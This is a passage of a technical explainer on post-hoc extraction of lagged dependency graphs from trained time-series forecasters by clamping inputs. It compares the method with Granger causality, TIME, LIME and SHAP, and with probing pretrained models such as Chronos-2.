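# Extracting a lagged dependency graph from a trained time-series forecaster, and how this differs from LIME and SHAP

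## What a dependency graph of a forecaster is

A forecasting model estimates the next values of several quantities from their recent past. If the model is a neural network, it is hard to tell from its weights which past values matter to which forecast. A dependency graph shows this with a node for each quantity and an arrow wherever the forecast of one quantity depends on past values of another. A number on each arrow gives the delay. An analyst can draw such a graph without examining the network's weights, by changing one past input at a time and recording which forecasts change. Redden, Wang and Li (2026) describe a recent method of this kind in *Causal-INSIGHT*. They note that the resulting graph shows what the trained model relies on, which matches real-world causes only under further assumptions.

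### Series, windows and lags

A time series is a list of measurements of one quantity at evenly spaced moments, such as the hourly level of a river. Several such lists over the same moments make up a multivariate series. A forecaster, or predictor, is a trained function that maps a stretch of past values, the input window, to predicted values. Lim and Zohren (2020), in *Time Series Forecasting With Deep Learning*, write the one-step-ahead case, leaving aside fixed facts such as a sensor's location, as

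ŷ(t+1) = f( y(t−k), …, y(t); x(t−k), …, x(t) )

where y is the series to forecast, x stands for the other inputs and k sets how far back the window reaches. A model with a fixed window cannot use anything older. The lag of an input is the number of time steps between it and the forecast it affects, so y(t) stands at lag 1 from the forecast of y(t+1).

Real forecasters have thousands or millions of weights, and nobody knows their graphs in advance. It helps to have one that is known exactly. Take three series, x, y and z, and a forecaster that computes

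x(t) = 0.5 x(t−1)

y(t) = 0.8 x(t−2)

z(t) = 0.6 y(t−1) + 0.3 z(t−1)

with forecasts on the left and observed past values on the right. Its graph has four arrows. One runs from x back to itself at lag 1, one from x to y at lag 2, one from y to z at lag 1, and one from z back to itself at lag 1. No arrow runs from x to z. If an analyst changes any past value of x and leaves the recorded values of y and z alone, the forecast of z stays where it was.

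However, x still affects z indirectly when the forecaster predicts several steps ahead by using its own forecasts as new inputs, which Lim and Zohren call the iterative approach. A rise of 1 in x then raises y by 0.8 two steps later, which raises z by 0.48 one step after that. z depends directly on y, because changing only y changes the forecast of z. Its dependence on x is mediated, because x affects z only through y.

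A graph's format determines how much of this it shows. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on finding causes in time series, distinguishes three formats. A full graph has a node for every variable at every time step, which becomes unmanageable for all but the shortest series. A window graph keeps just enough time steps to show each influence once with its lag, so for the running example it would contain an arrow from x(t−2) to y(t). A summary graph has one node per variable and shows only which variables affect which, so it would show that x affects y but not that the effect takes two steps. Summary graphs can contain cycles, such as the arrows from x and z to themselves in this example, but window graphs cannot because their arrows run forward in time.

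Many methods use an intermediate form, a summary graph with one delay on each arrow. This is enough for the example, but it couldn't show both delays if a forecaster used x at lag 2 and lag 7 to predict y.

A graph of this sort is a global summary, which describes the model's behaviour over many inputs. A local attribution scores how much each input contributed to one prediction. If y(t−1) is 10 and z(t−1) is 2, the forecast of z is 6.6. Measured against a baseline of zero, y contributes 6 of that and z contributes 0.6. If y were 0 an hour later, it would contribute nothing to that forecast, but the rule for z would still depend on y. LIME and SHAP, the best-known methods for explaining single predictions, produce local attributions. Global explanations for time series are scarcer. *INSIGHTS* (2026) reports that there is no reliable global approach for time-series predictors that works across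 model types. It offers one that produces a small set of informative segments of the series for a person to inspect, rather than a graph.

### Three graphs that are easy to confuse

An arrow from x to y can mean at least three things, and much of the confusion in this field comes from switching between these meanings.

The data graph shows the direct causes in the system that produced the data, with cause defined by intervention. Under Butler and colleagues' definition of structural causality, one variable causes another if forcing the first to different values would change the probability distribution of the second. The intervention need only be possible in principle. This definition includes indirect causes, since forcing x in a system built like the running example would shift z as well as y. The data graph therefore has arrows only for direct causes, and indirect causes can be traced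 by following the arrows.

The Granger graph shows which past series improve the best possible forecast. It goes back to the economist Clive Granger. As Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, put it, Y causes X if

σ²(X | U) < σ²(X | U − Y)

Here σ² is the variance of the error made by the best unbiased least-squares forecast of X. U is all the information in the universe up to the previous step, and U − Y is the same information without the series Y. Granger called the use of U the one "completely unreal" part of the definition and replaced it with a chosen set of recorded series. Adding or removing a third series can therefore change whether Y counts as causing X. He also defined a causality lag, the shortest delay at which Y's values help forecast X. A graph with lags needs a separate test for each lag, as in *Causal Lag Structure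 Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026), where Y Granger-causes X at lag k if dropping that single past value of Y changes the best forecast.

In the running example, leaving out a series changes the Granger graph. Suppose the data come from the same three equations, with independent random noise added to each. When all three series are recorded, x adds nothing to the best forecast of z. If y is left out, the best forecast of z becomes 0.48 x(t−3) + 0.3 z(t−1), and the graph gains an arrow from x to z at lag 3. The arrow correctly shows that x helps predict z, but it would be a mistake to read it as a direct mechanism.

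The model graph describes the function that one forecaster happened to learn in training, not the best possible forecast. *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series* (Tank et al., 2018) provides the link to Granger causality. It models each series i as a function g of all the past values, plus noise, and calls series j non-causal for i if g returns the same value whatever the past of j. Applying this test to the trained forecaster instead of g, one lag at a time, defines the model graph.

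A small case pulls all three apart. Rain falls on some hills, independently from hour to hour, and nobody measures it. Gauge A stands on one stream and responds after one hour; gauge B stands on another stream and responds after two. In deviations from their averages,

a(t) = u(t−1) + noise

b(t) = u(t−2) + noise

where u is the rain and every term on the right has variance 1. In the data graph there is no arrow between the gauges, since pouring a tank of water in at A would do nothing at B. The Granger graph does have one. The reading a(t−1) contains the rain u(t−2), and using it cuts the error variance for b(t) from 2 to 1.5, so A points to B at lag 1.

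The model graph depends on the forecaster. One trained on years of readings will learn a rule for B close to 0.5 a(t−1), and its graph will agree with Granger's. One trained on fifty hours might learn 0.45 a(t−1) + 0.1 b(t−1), which adds an arrow from B to itself that is in neither the data graph nor Granger's. A third, given only B's history, forecasts worse than the other two and has no arrow from A to B, so its graph agrees with the data graph about the two gauges only by accident.

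Nauta, Bucur and Seifert (2019), in *Causal Discovery with Attention-Based Convolutional Neural Networks*, also warn that when a common cause reaches one series after one time step and another after four, a method that doesn't account for the common cause draws a false arrow between the two effects.

### When the three coincide

With all three series on record and independent noise in each equation, the running example is a case of full agreement. The data, the best forecast and the forecaster share the same four arrows. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, prove a general result of this kind. They measure how sensitive the predicted distribution of variable i is to variable j at lag ℓ:

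H = E[ ( ∂ log p(X_i(t) | past) / ∂X_j(t−ℓ) )² ]

The derivative measures how the log-probability of the next value changes when one past input changes slightly, and the average is over the data. Under four assumptions and some smoothness conditions, H is positive exactly when the data graph has an arrow from j to i at lag ℓ. If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, the sensitivity of the ordinary point forecast can be used instead. In the running example, the average squared sensitivity is 0.64 for x(t−2) on y, 0.36 for y(t−1) on z, and zero for every past value of x on z.

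The most important assumption is that there are no hidden common causes, which is usually called causal sufficiency. The gauges violate it. Wang and colleagues make a slightly weaker assumption, allowing unrecorded influences as long as these create no spurious dependence between a series and something that is not its cause. *SCDM* (2026), which presents a recent method for learning such graphs, names causal sufficiency as the assumption most likely to fail in practice. This seems right, because few people who record a river, a market or a patient record everything that drives it.

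Effects within a single time step must also be absent. Granger noted that slow recording often produces such effects. If Y acts on X after one unit of time but the data are recorded every two units, the influence appears immediate. Time order then no longer shows which variable influences the other, because the present value of each helps predict that of the other. This matters for Redden and colleagues, whose forecasters can use the other variables at lag 0 when predicting a value, and who therefore allow arrows with zero delay.

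The window must also reach back as far as the longest true lag. If the window in the running example covers only one step, it excludes x(t−2). The best remaining forecast of y then uses x(t−1), y(t−1) and z(t−1) together, because each contains some information about the missing value. Even the best forecaster for that window therefore yields a graph that loses one correct arrow into y and gains three wrong ones.

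Faithfulness, the fourth assumption, rules out influences that cancel exactly. Adding a direct term −0.48 x(t−3) to the equation for z would cancel the effect of x through y. A comparison of x and z alone would then show no relation, even though x affects z both directly and through y. A forecaster that also takes y as input would still need x(t−3) to predict z. Wang and colleagues regard exact cancellation as a minor concern because, in linear Gaussian systems, the coefficients that produce it make up a vanishingly small share of all possible ones.

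These four conditions tie the data graph to the best possible forecast. A real forecaster must also come close to that forecast. Low error is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because a model with a wrong delay can adjust its other coefficients and predict almost as well, as *When Does Forecasting Reveal Temporal Structure?* (2026) explains. A model that outputs only an expected value can also miss arrows. *Granger Causality in Extremes* (2024) points to systems in which one series changes the variance of another but not its mean, and such a model cannot show that dependence.

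A single graph with lags also makes sense only if the same arrows hold at all times, which Butler and colleagues call causal stationarity. This condition is so common that authors often leave it implicit. The distribution of the series can still change over time. In a random walk, for example, each value is the last one plus noise, so the variance grows without limit, but the single arrow from each value to the next stays the same.

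The noise in all these examples is there for a reason. Granger wrote that his theory does not apply to series without randomness, and the running example shows why. Without noise, y simply halves at every step, so 0.5 y(t−1) forecasts it as perfectly as 0.8 x(t−2) does, and no record of the data could tell the two rules apart. Butler and colleagues give a chaotic case:

X(t) = 3.9 X(t−1) (1 − X(t−1))

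Y(t) = 3.7 Y(t−1) (1 − Y(t−1) − 0.2 X(t−1))

In this example, X drives Y and Y does not affect X. Each series is perfectly predictable from its own past, so neither can improve the forecast of the other. The strict definition of Granger causality therefore gives no arrow in either direction and misses the true one from X to Y. X(t) can also be written as an exact function of Y(t) and Y(t−1), which has been taken to mean that a Granger test would report a false arrow from Y to X, but the strict definition does not produce that error.

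### Graphs built during training

The first neural methods for lagged graphs built the graph into the forecaster. Tank and colleagues trained a separate network for each target series, because in a shared network the influences on different targets run through the same hidden units. They added a penalty that pushes all the weights leaving an unneeded input series to exactly zero, and a layered version that also removes longer lags. The connections that remained after training formed the graph. In 2019, Nauta and colleagues followed with TCDF, which also uses one network per target. They took candidate causes from the network's attention scores, which weight the input series, and delays from its convolution weights, then shuffled each candidate's values to check that the forecast got worse. Kong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CausalFormer*, objected that the remaining layers also shape the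 forecast. They designed a transformer, trained it on prediction, and traced relevance scores backwards through all its layers to obtain the arrows and lags. Each method used more of the trained network than the last, but all of them required a network designed to produce a graph. They don't help someone who wants to know what an existing forecaster relies on, because the graph from a second, more readable network would describe that network instead. Post-hoc extraction keeps the existing model frozen and needs only its inputs and outputs. Redden and colleagues even apply it to CausalFormer, treating it as a black box.

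## Clamping an input and reading the response

Redden and colleagues probed forecasters by overwriting one recorded value, running the model again and comparing the two sets of forecasts. They tested CausalFormer as well as a plain multilayer network, a convolutional network and a recurrent network.

Two papers from 2020 had already done something similar with particular networks. *Machine Learning Link Inference of Noisy Delay-coupled Networks with Opto-Electronic Experimental Tests* used a reservoir computer, a recurrent network in which training adjusts only the output layer. The paper calculated how a tiny change at one node would spread through the trained model, and drew a link with delay k if another node changed k steps later. *A Graph Neural Network Framework for Causal Inference in Brain Networks* perturbed one region's input to a network trained on brain signals, and compared the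 forecasts for the other regions with and without the change.

### The steps and their cost

The analyst first fixes the model's weights and turns off random elements such as dropout. If the model draws random samples to make a forecast, both runs should use the same random numbers. Otherwise, the forecasts would differ even with identical inputs.

Let X be the record of N series over T time steps. One pass through the model gives the baseline:

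X̂ = f(X)

X̂ holds a forecast for every variable at every time step. The analyst then clamps variable i, replacing its value at a single time t₀ with a chosen value x*:

X⁽ⁱ⁾(k, t) = x* if k = i and t = t₀, and X(k, t) otherwise

Redden and colleagues always clamp the first time step, t₀ = 0. They usually set x* to the largest value the variable takes in the data, though they use zero for brain scans, and other replacement values are possible. A second pass gives the clamped forecasts X̂⁽ⁱ⁾, and the absolute differences form the influence tensor:

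S(i, j, t) = | X̂⁽ⁱ⁾(j, t) − X̂(j, t) |

Each entry says how far the forecast of variable j at time t moved when the analyst clamped variable i. For each pair of variables, the analyst keeps the largest entry and its position:

peak(i, j) = max over t of S(i, j, t)

lag(i, j) = the t at which S(i, j, t) is largest

The lag is the peak's position minus the clamp time t₀, so with t₀ = 0 it is just the position. The peaks are candidate arrows, and a scoring rule called Qbic later removes some of them. Using only the peak gives one lag per pair, but any other lags remain visible in S.

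Clamping takes one forward pass per variable plus a baseline pass, so a record of 50 variables needs 51 passes. This count assumes that the model returns forecasts for the whole record in one pass. Many forecasters take one window and return one forecast. For those, the analyst has to clamp each variable at each lag in turn, which takes N × K + 1 passes per window for N variables and K time steps.

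### One-step and fed-back forecasts

In the running example, suppose x ranges from 0 to 1 and its recorded value at the clamped time is 0.2. Clamping it to 1.0 raises it by 0.8. The forecast of x one step later changes by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the forecast of y two steps later changes by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The forecast of z never changes, because its rule does not use x.

The result changes if the model feeds its own forecasts back as inputs, because x can then affect z through y. The raised forecast of y replaces the recorded value, and z rises by 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.384 at lag 3.

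| Lag | x, recorded inputs | y, recorded inputs | z, recorded inputs | x, fed back | y, fed back | z, fed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.384 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.307 |

With fed-back forecasts, the peak rule produces an arrow from x to z at lag 3 that is not in the model graph. A threshold on size would not remove it, because the false response, at 0.384, is almost as large as the real response of x to itself, at 0.40. Repeating the run with x clamped and y held at its baseline forecasts does remove it. The response of z disappears, which shows that it came through y.

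Redden and colleagues avoid the problem by feeding the model the recorded series throughout, so their forecast three steps after the clamp still uses the recorded values in between. The brain-network study compared forecasts over several future steps, so some of the connections it found may pass through a third region.

### Why one clamp can miss an arrow

A linear forecaster shows exactly what a response measures. Let a(k, j, ℓ) be the coefficient on variable k at lag ℓ in the forecast of variable j:

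X̂(j, t) = c(j) + Σₖ Σ_ℓ a(k, j, ℓ) X(k, t − ℓ)

Clamping variable i at t₀ changes one term of this sum in each forecast. Everything else cancels when the analyst subtracts the baseline, leaving

S(i, j, t₀ + ℓ) = | a(i, j, ℓ) | × | x* − X(i, t₀) |

The response is therefore the absolute value of the coefficient times the distance between the clamped and recorded values, and only the coefficient is a property of the model.

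If x is 0.95 when the analyst clamps it to 1.0, the forecast of y moves by 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and the forecast of x moves by 0.025. An analyst who discards responses below 0.05 would then lose both arrows out of x, even though the forecaster has not changed. If the recorded value of x were exactly 1.0, every response would be zero.

The published procedure has a weakness in that it clamps each variable only once, at the start of the record. Redden and colleagues argue that in roughly stationary data any clamp time gives equivalent responses, apart from edge effects. The formula supports this for the lags but not for the sizes of the responses, which depend on each variable's value at the moment of clamping and determine which arrows remain in the graph. The start of the record is also an awkward place to clamp, because the first few forecasts have little history behind them.

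One remedy is to divide each response by the size of the change in the input. In the example, 0.64/0.8 and 0.04/0.05 both give 0.8, the true coefficient. *PAX-TS* (Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou, 2025) does this with a forecaster's response to small changes in each series at each time step. It uses six sizes of change, from −10% to +10%, and reports that the ratio hardly varies between changes in the same direction. Division is impossible when the clamp equals the recorded value, because the change is zero, and the ratio becomes unreliable when the change is tiny.

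The other remedy is to repeat the clamp in many windows and at many times, then average the responses. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average distance from a clamp at 1.0 is 0.5, so the average response of y is 0.40. Only one window in twenty has x within 0.05 of the clamp.

A nonlinear forecaster's responses need averaging even after division, because its sensitivity varies. A river forecaster may respond to rain only when the soil is already wet, so a single dry window would show no arrow from rain to river level. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) measures how each simulated zebrafish neuron affects the others one step later. It avoids using a single state because a neuron near the limit of its response hardly reacts to anything. Wang and colleagues shifted each input of a transformer by one standard deviation and averaged the effects. The averages correlated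 strongly with gradient-based scores, more closely for linear data than for nonlinear data.

Warm weather lowers electricity demand in winter and raises it in summer, so signed responses to temperature could average to nearly zero over a year. Taking absolute values before averaging keeps the arrow from temperature to demand but discards its sign. It also stops small accidental responses from cancelling, so weak false arrows remain in the graph.

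Averaging can still miss some joint effects. Suppose a forecaster predicts an alarm only when pressure and temperature are both high. In a window where both are low, raising either one changes nothing. Other windows will reveal the dependence if some have one variable high and the other low. Now suppose a plant has two identical sensors and the forecaster uses the lower of the two readings. Raising one reading never changes the forecast, because the other stays at the old value. The graph therefore lacks both arrows, although the forecast depends entirely on these two inputs.

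Redden and colleagues acknowledge that clamping one variable at a time mainly captures separate influences. Clamping pairs would find the sensors, but 50 variables make 1,225 pairs, and each pair could be tested with different delays between the two clamps.

### Preparing the model

A forecaster must not receive the value it is supposed to predict as input. Otherwise it could copy that value, and its graph would consist of arrows from each variable to itself at lag 0. In Redden and colleagues' setup, the forecast of one variable may use the present values of the others, so they prevent copying by putting a mask in front of every network. For variable j at time t, the mask admits all variables at lags 1 to K − 1 and the other variables at lag 0, but blocks j itself at lag 0. The mask must be in place during training, because a model that has learned to copy will not learn anything else if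 an analyst blocks that input afterwards.

Clamping can test an existing model for leakage, since changing y(t) should not change the forecast of y(t). This won't catch a leak through another series. If the data include the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, each column reveals the other at lag 0. Smoothing can also leak the target into earlier inputs. A three-point centred average at t − 1 includes x(t), so even an input at lag 1 contains part of the value being forecast.

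Some forecasters take several series but process each one separately, using the same weights. Their graphs can't have arrows between series, however strong the relationships in the data. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) confirmed this for the basic version of Google's TimesFM-2.5, which takes one series at a time. Changing one series left the forecast for another exactly the same. An analyst who didn't know about this design might report that the series were unrelated.

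How the analyst presents the data can have the same effect. *Chronos-2* (2025), the report on an Amazon forecaster, describes two alternating kinds of layer. One combines information over time within a series, and the other combines it across the series in a group. The user decides which series form a group, and series in separate groups cannot influence one another.

Many forecasters normalise each input window. In the usual scheme, described in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (2026), the model subtracts the window's mean, divides by its standard deviation, makes the forecast and reverses the scaling. *NoRIN* (2026) calls this scheme "near-universal" in modern forecasters. It is a problem for clamping because changing one value changes the mean and standard deviation, and therefore every rescaled value in the window.

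The formulas in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) make it possible to work out the size of the effect. Take a forecaster that scales each series separately and predicts y from x at lag 2 alone, with a coefficient of 0.8 on the scaled value. Leaving out the scheme's learned constants, its forecast is

ŷ(t) = μ_y + 0.8 σ_y ( x(t−2) − μ_x ) / σ_x

where μ and σ are the window's means and standard deviations. Let the window have 20 steps, with μ_x = 0.5, σ_x = 0.1, σ_y = 0.1, x(t−2) = 0.7 and x(t−7) = 0.5. Clamping x(t−2) to 1.0 raises the forecast by 0.11. Clamping x(t−7) to 1.0 should do nothing, but it raises μ_x to 0.525 and σ_x to 0.148, and the forecast falls by 0.065. A lag that the core of the model never uses gets more than half the response of the lag it does use.

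The complete model does depend on x(t−7) because it includes the scaling, but analysts are rarely interested in that dependence. If the preprocessing is accessible, the best solution is to keep μ and σ at their unclamped values. Otherwise, small changes are better than extreme ones. For a very small change in this example, the response at lag 7 is about 7% of that at lag 2, and a longer window lowers it further. Scaling by constants computed once from the training data avoids the issue altogether.

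**Forecasts of several steps at once.** A model that outputs a whole stretch of future values needs some bookkeeping. If the window has b steps, a response at forecast step h to a change at input position s has lag

ℓ = b − s + h

A fixed lag appears as a diagonal line when the responses are plotted on a grid of input steps against forecast steps. Kreuzer and colleagues found such diagonals in a monthly rainfall forecaster with b = 20 input steps. Changes at input steps 4 and 16 strongly affected forecast step 8, at lags of 24 and 12 months. A less accurate model on the same data relied almost entirely on the last input step.

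A more basic difficulty is that each forecast step has its own graph. In the running example, the best forecast of z three steps ahead, using only values up to time t, is

ẑ(t+3) = 0.48 x(t) + 0.144 x(t−1) + 0.054 y(t) + 0.027 z(t)

A model that learns this rule depends directly on x, because y(t+2), through which x influences z in the data, is not one of its inputs. Clamping x from 0.2 to 1.0 again moves z by 0.384. If forecasts were fed back as inputs, the analyst could hold y fixed and show that the influence is indirect, but here there is no intermediate forecast to hold. It is safest to read only the first forecast step, clamping the input at each lag in turn. Redden and colleagues leave models with several forecast steps to future work.

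### Probing pretrained forecasters

Chronos-2 and TimesFM are forecasters trained once on a large collection of series and then applied to new data without further training. *Chronos-2* (2026), a later paper on the Amazon model, proposes extracting explicit causal graphs from the model's internal representations as future work. It is already possible to clamp the inputs of these models, but the result must be interpreted differently.

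An ordinary forecaster stores the relationships between its series in its weights, but a pretrained one has to infer them from the history it receives with each request, so its graph depends on that history as well as the model. Clamping an input therefore changes both the value the model forecasts from and the evidence it uses to infer the relationships. An extreme clamp is an outlier in that evidence, which is another reason to prefer small changes with pretrained models.

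Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, ran the closest test to the clamping procedure. They generated pairs of series in which Y is a delayed, noisy copy of X:

Y(t) = β X(t − L) + √(1 − β²) ε(t)

Here X and ε are independent noise with variance 1, and the delay L is 8 or 16 steps. Each model received 512 past steps and forecast the next eight. The researchers raised and lowered each relevant past value of X by 0.5, took the change in the forecast per unit of input, and averaged over windows. This gave an 8 × 8 matrix J. Ideally each past value of X affects only the forecast step that copies it, with strength β, so the ideal matrix is β times the identity matrix I. Their error measure is

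E = ‖J − βI‖ / ‖βI‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A perfect response scores 0, and no response at all scores 1.

With β = 0.6, a delay of 8 and the future values of X also supplied, Chronos-2 scored 0.19, TiRex-2 0.73, TimesFM-3 0.96, and CITRAS-FM and t₀ almost exactly 1. Five forecasters given the same data would therefore produce very different graphs, some with no arrow from X to Y. The dependence was detectable in the data, since a simple regression fitted to the same histories picked the correct lag in all 1,280 windows in the stronger cases, with β at 0.8 or 1.

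The models also respond less when the delay is longer. In another experiment, Choi and colleagues supplied a history with nine examples of an event in one series and the response in another, then compared forecasts with and without a new event. At zero delay, Chronos-2 produced 47% of the true response and TimesFM-3 produced 53%. At a delay of 64 steps, both produced less than 1%, while a regression fitted to the same history still produced 67%. Probing these models would reveal short-lag arrows but miss long-lag ones that the data support.

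The opposite error also occurs. All five models changed their forecasts of Y when the researchers replaced future values of X that carried no extra information. Even when X and Y were unrelated, the forecasts changed by between 0.007 and 0.07 on average. A small response is therefore normal for these models. An analyst can gauge its usual size by adding an unrelated series to the input and clamping that too.

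How the user supplies a series affects the graph. Pretrained models often distinguish past covariates, which are extra series known only up to the present, from future covariates, whose future values the user also provides. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) reports a simple test with random walks in which Chronos-2 correctly reproduced the target when given an identical series as a future covariate. For TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2, Choi and colleagues found that supplying uninformative future values of X made the models' response to X's past values more accurate.

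TimesFM-2.5 is an extreme case. Its covariate add-on, which Won (2026) examined in *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, fits a regression on values from the same time step, so any arrow from a covariate must have lag 0, whatever the delay in the data. When Won added 32 delayed copies of the input as covariates, the size of the response rose from almost nothing to between 0.81 and 1.08 times the true size, but its timing and shape were still poor. TabPFN-TS, another pretrained model, also responded mostly to same-time values by default. That may be enough for simple relationships. Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS* that TabPFN-TS captured these better than Chronos-2, especially at short horizons.

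Won's main test used simulated machines, for which the true effect of a changed input is known. Chronos-2's forecasts moved in the right direction, but by only 0.33 to 0.80 of the true amount. Part of the shortfall arises because the model compresses large inputs by taking the inverse hyperbolic sine of the rescaled value. A value four standard deviations from the mean enters the network only 2.4 times as large as a value one standard deviation away, so an extreme clamp adds less than its size suggests. The forecasts also had timing errors, which compression doesn't explain. On a simple oscillator, the response to a brief pulse had a correlation of only 0.69 with the true response over time, so a lag read from the peak of such a curve could easily be wrong.

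Bai tested whether a response of this kind reflects an effect or only an association. He gave the models histories from two kinds of system, in both of which raising X by 1 raises Y by 1 at the same step. In one, a hidden variable drove both series, and in the other, X varied independently of it. A model that had identified the effect would respond equally in both, but Chronos-2's immediate response was on average 0.77 larger when the hidden variable drove both series. Clamping measures the model's response correctly, but the size of that response is weak evidence of what would happen if someone changed X in the real system.

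Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, argue that changing individual values in a time series has no clear meaning, so they change the process that generates the data instead. In one test they varied how strongly each value depends on the previous one, kept the random noise the same, and found that Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 both overestimated persistence. This is a good way to learn which patterns a model preserves, but it can't replace clamping here because it alters the whole history at once and so can't show which past value a forecast depended on.

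Wang and colleagues used gradient-based scores to extract a lagged graph from Chronos-2 on three linear datasets. The model received 20 blocks of 16 time steps and predicted the next block. Its forecasts were good, but the graph was "suboptimal". The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning general patterns from noisy series and to the lack of built-in labels identifying each variable. Adding labels improved the graph, even when the labels were random numbers. Fine-tuning on the data being analyzed improved both the graph and the forecasts.

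## Other ways to perturb the input

Clamping replaces a recorded value with another, and the choice of replacement determines what the model's response means. Using an extreme value shows how the model reacts to a shock, while using a value from a different week shows how much accuracy the model loses without the right one. Neighbouring values in a time series are usually alike, so changing one alone, whatever the replacement, can create an off-distribution input, a combination of values that rarely or never occurs in the data.

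### Inputs outside the data

In a series with mean 0 and variance 1, where each value is 0.95 times the previous one plus normally distributed noise, about one value in 44 is above 2, so a reading of 2 is not unusual. But when a value falls between two readings of 0, its standard deviation is only 0.23. Clamping that value to 2 puts it almost nine of these standard deviations from its expected value, and no realistic training set contains such a spike.

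The forecaster still returns a number for this input, but training did little to determine that number. Suppose y(t) is 0.8 x(t−2) plus noise with variance 1. A forecaster that learns this rule has a mean squared error of 1. Another that splits the weight, computing 0.4 x(t−1) + 0.4 x(t−2), has an error of 1.016, because the two values of x rarely differ by much. On a short record, training could produce either model. Clamping one lag at a time then gives one arrow from x to y for the first model and two for the second.

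Both graphs describe their models correctly, but an analyst who uses them to learn about the data is relying on the part of the model that the data constrained least. Neural networks add a further problem, because their response to a spike may not be proportional to their response to ordinary changes.

### Extreme values and zeros

Redden and colleagues usually clamp to the maximum because they want a "strong but plausible deviation". For brain scans they clamp to zero, because zero has its own meaning there. Both choices keep the value within the range of its series, but neither ensures that it fits with the values around it.

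The maximum also depends on the length of the record. Among 1,000 independent normal values, the largest is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and among 100,000 it is about 4.4. A single faulty reading can push it much higher. A high percentile, such as the 95th, is less sensitive to both.

In a nonlinear model, the size of the clamp can change which arrow looks strongest, whereas in a linear model it only rescales the responses. Suppose a forecast depends on two inputs through tanh(u) + 0.4 v, where tanh is a curve that flattens out at 1, and both inputs start at 0. Clamping each to 1 gives responses of 0.76 for u and 0.40 for v. Clamping each to 3 gives 0.995 and 1.2, so the order reverses. An analyst who keeps only the strongest arrows would therefore draw a different graph depending on the clamp size. It is safest to repeat the clamp at several sizes and keep the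 arrows that remain strong at all of them.

The meaning of zero depends on how the data are scaled. In standardised data, zero is the mean, so clamping an input to zero shows what happens when that input is average. This is a small perturbation, because it moves a normally distributed input by 0.8 standard deviations on average, whereas clamping it to 3 moves it by about 3. In raw data, zero may be impossible, as with air pressure, or common, as with rainfall. Setting a whole series to zero gives the model a flat line, which may be as unlike the training data as a spike.

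### Borrowed and shuffled values

A replacement taken from the data is at least a value that the series has really had. Sood and Craven (2022), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, built a method called TIME on this idea. It works on models that map a window of several series to one target, such as a patient's risk of dying. To test series j between time steps k₁ and k₂, they cut out that stretch, paste in the same stretch from another window chosen at random, and leave everything else as recorded. The importance of the stretch is the average rise in the model's error:

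I(j, k₁, k₂) = mean of [ error with the borrowed stretch − original error ]

The average runs over all windows and many random shuffles. The score differs from the influence tensor in that it measures lost accuracy, while the tensor measures any change in the forecast. A small calculation shows why this matters. Let the true effect of an input be b, the model's coefficient c, and the input's variance V. With only this one input, borrowing values raises the mean squared error by

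(b² + c²) V − (b − c)² V = 2bcV

If the model uses an input that has no real effect, b = 0 and the score is zero, however large c is. Clamping would find that arrow, but TIME would miss it. If b and c have opposite signs, the score is negative because the model does better without the input. Sood and Craven point out that running their test in reverse can expose overfitting of this kind.

TIME tests whether a series matters at all, then which stretch of it matters, then whether the order of values within the stretch matters. Each is a permutation test with the p-value

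p = (1 + number of shuffles with error no higher than the original) / (1 + number of shuffles)

A series that fails one test does not go on to the next, and a correction for multiple tests aims to keep false findings to 10% of all findings. To locate the stretch, the method extends one block from the start of the window and another from the end. Each block grows while its importance stays below (1 − γ)/2 of the whole series' importance, or 0.5% when γ = 0.99. The method discards both blocks and keeps the range of lags between them, so for a model that uses only lags 2 and 7, it would keep every lag from 2 to 7.

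Sood and Craven tried this on 100 synthetic datasets. Each had 1,000 windows of ten series over 20 time steps, and a known model that used five of the series. The table compares TIME with some of the alternatives. SAGE is a global relative of SHAP, and the researchers combined LIME's local scores into global ones.

| Method | Relevant series found | Share of findings that were false |
|---|---|---|
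| TIME | 93% | 4% |
| Shuffling single time steps | 84% | 16% |
| SAGE | 81% | 19% |
| LIME | 71% | 29% |
| Setting values to zero | 68% | 32% |

The researchers gave the other methods an advantage by supplying the true number of relevant series, which TIME had to determine. But the comparison also favored TIME, because each true model used one unbroken stretch per series, as TIME assumes.

Adding significance tests to the shuffling of single time steps cut the share of relevant series found from 84% to 33%, probably because there were too few shuffles. With 50 shuffles, the number used for TIME, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. The usual correction for 200 tests at the 10% level accepts a p-value that high only if at least 40 time steps reach it. A single time step would need about 2,000 shuffles to pass on its own. The same limit applies to any lagged graph that depends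 on a separate permutation test for each arrow.

They also applied TIME to a recurrent network that predicts deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. TIME kept 31 of the 76 inputs, mostly in the later hours. A network retrained on only those stretches had an AUROC of 0.835, against 0.838 for the original. AUROC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived, so guessing gives 0.5. Retraining on 31 inputs and stretches picked at random still gave 0.801 on average. The inputs share so much information that retraining is a weak check on which of them the original network used.

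**Shuffling a whole series.** Bi, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *UnCLe*, put all the values of one series in random order and rerun the trained model on the entire record. At each time step they compute

gain(j → i, t) = max( 0, squared error of i with j shuffled − original squared error of i )

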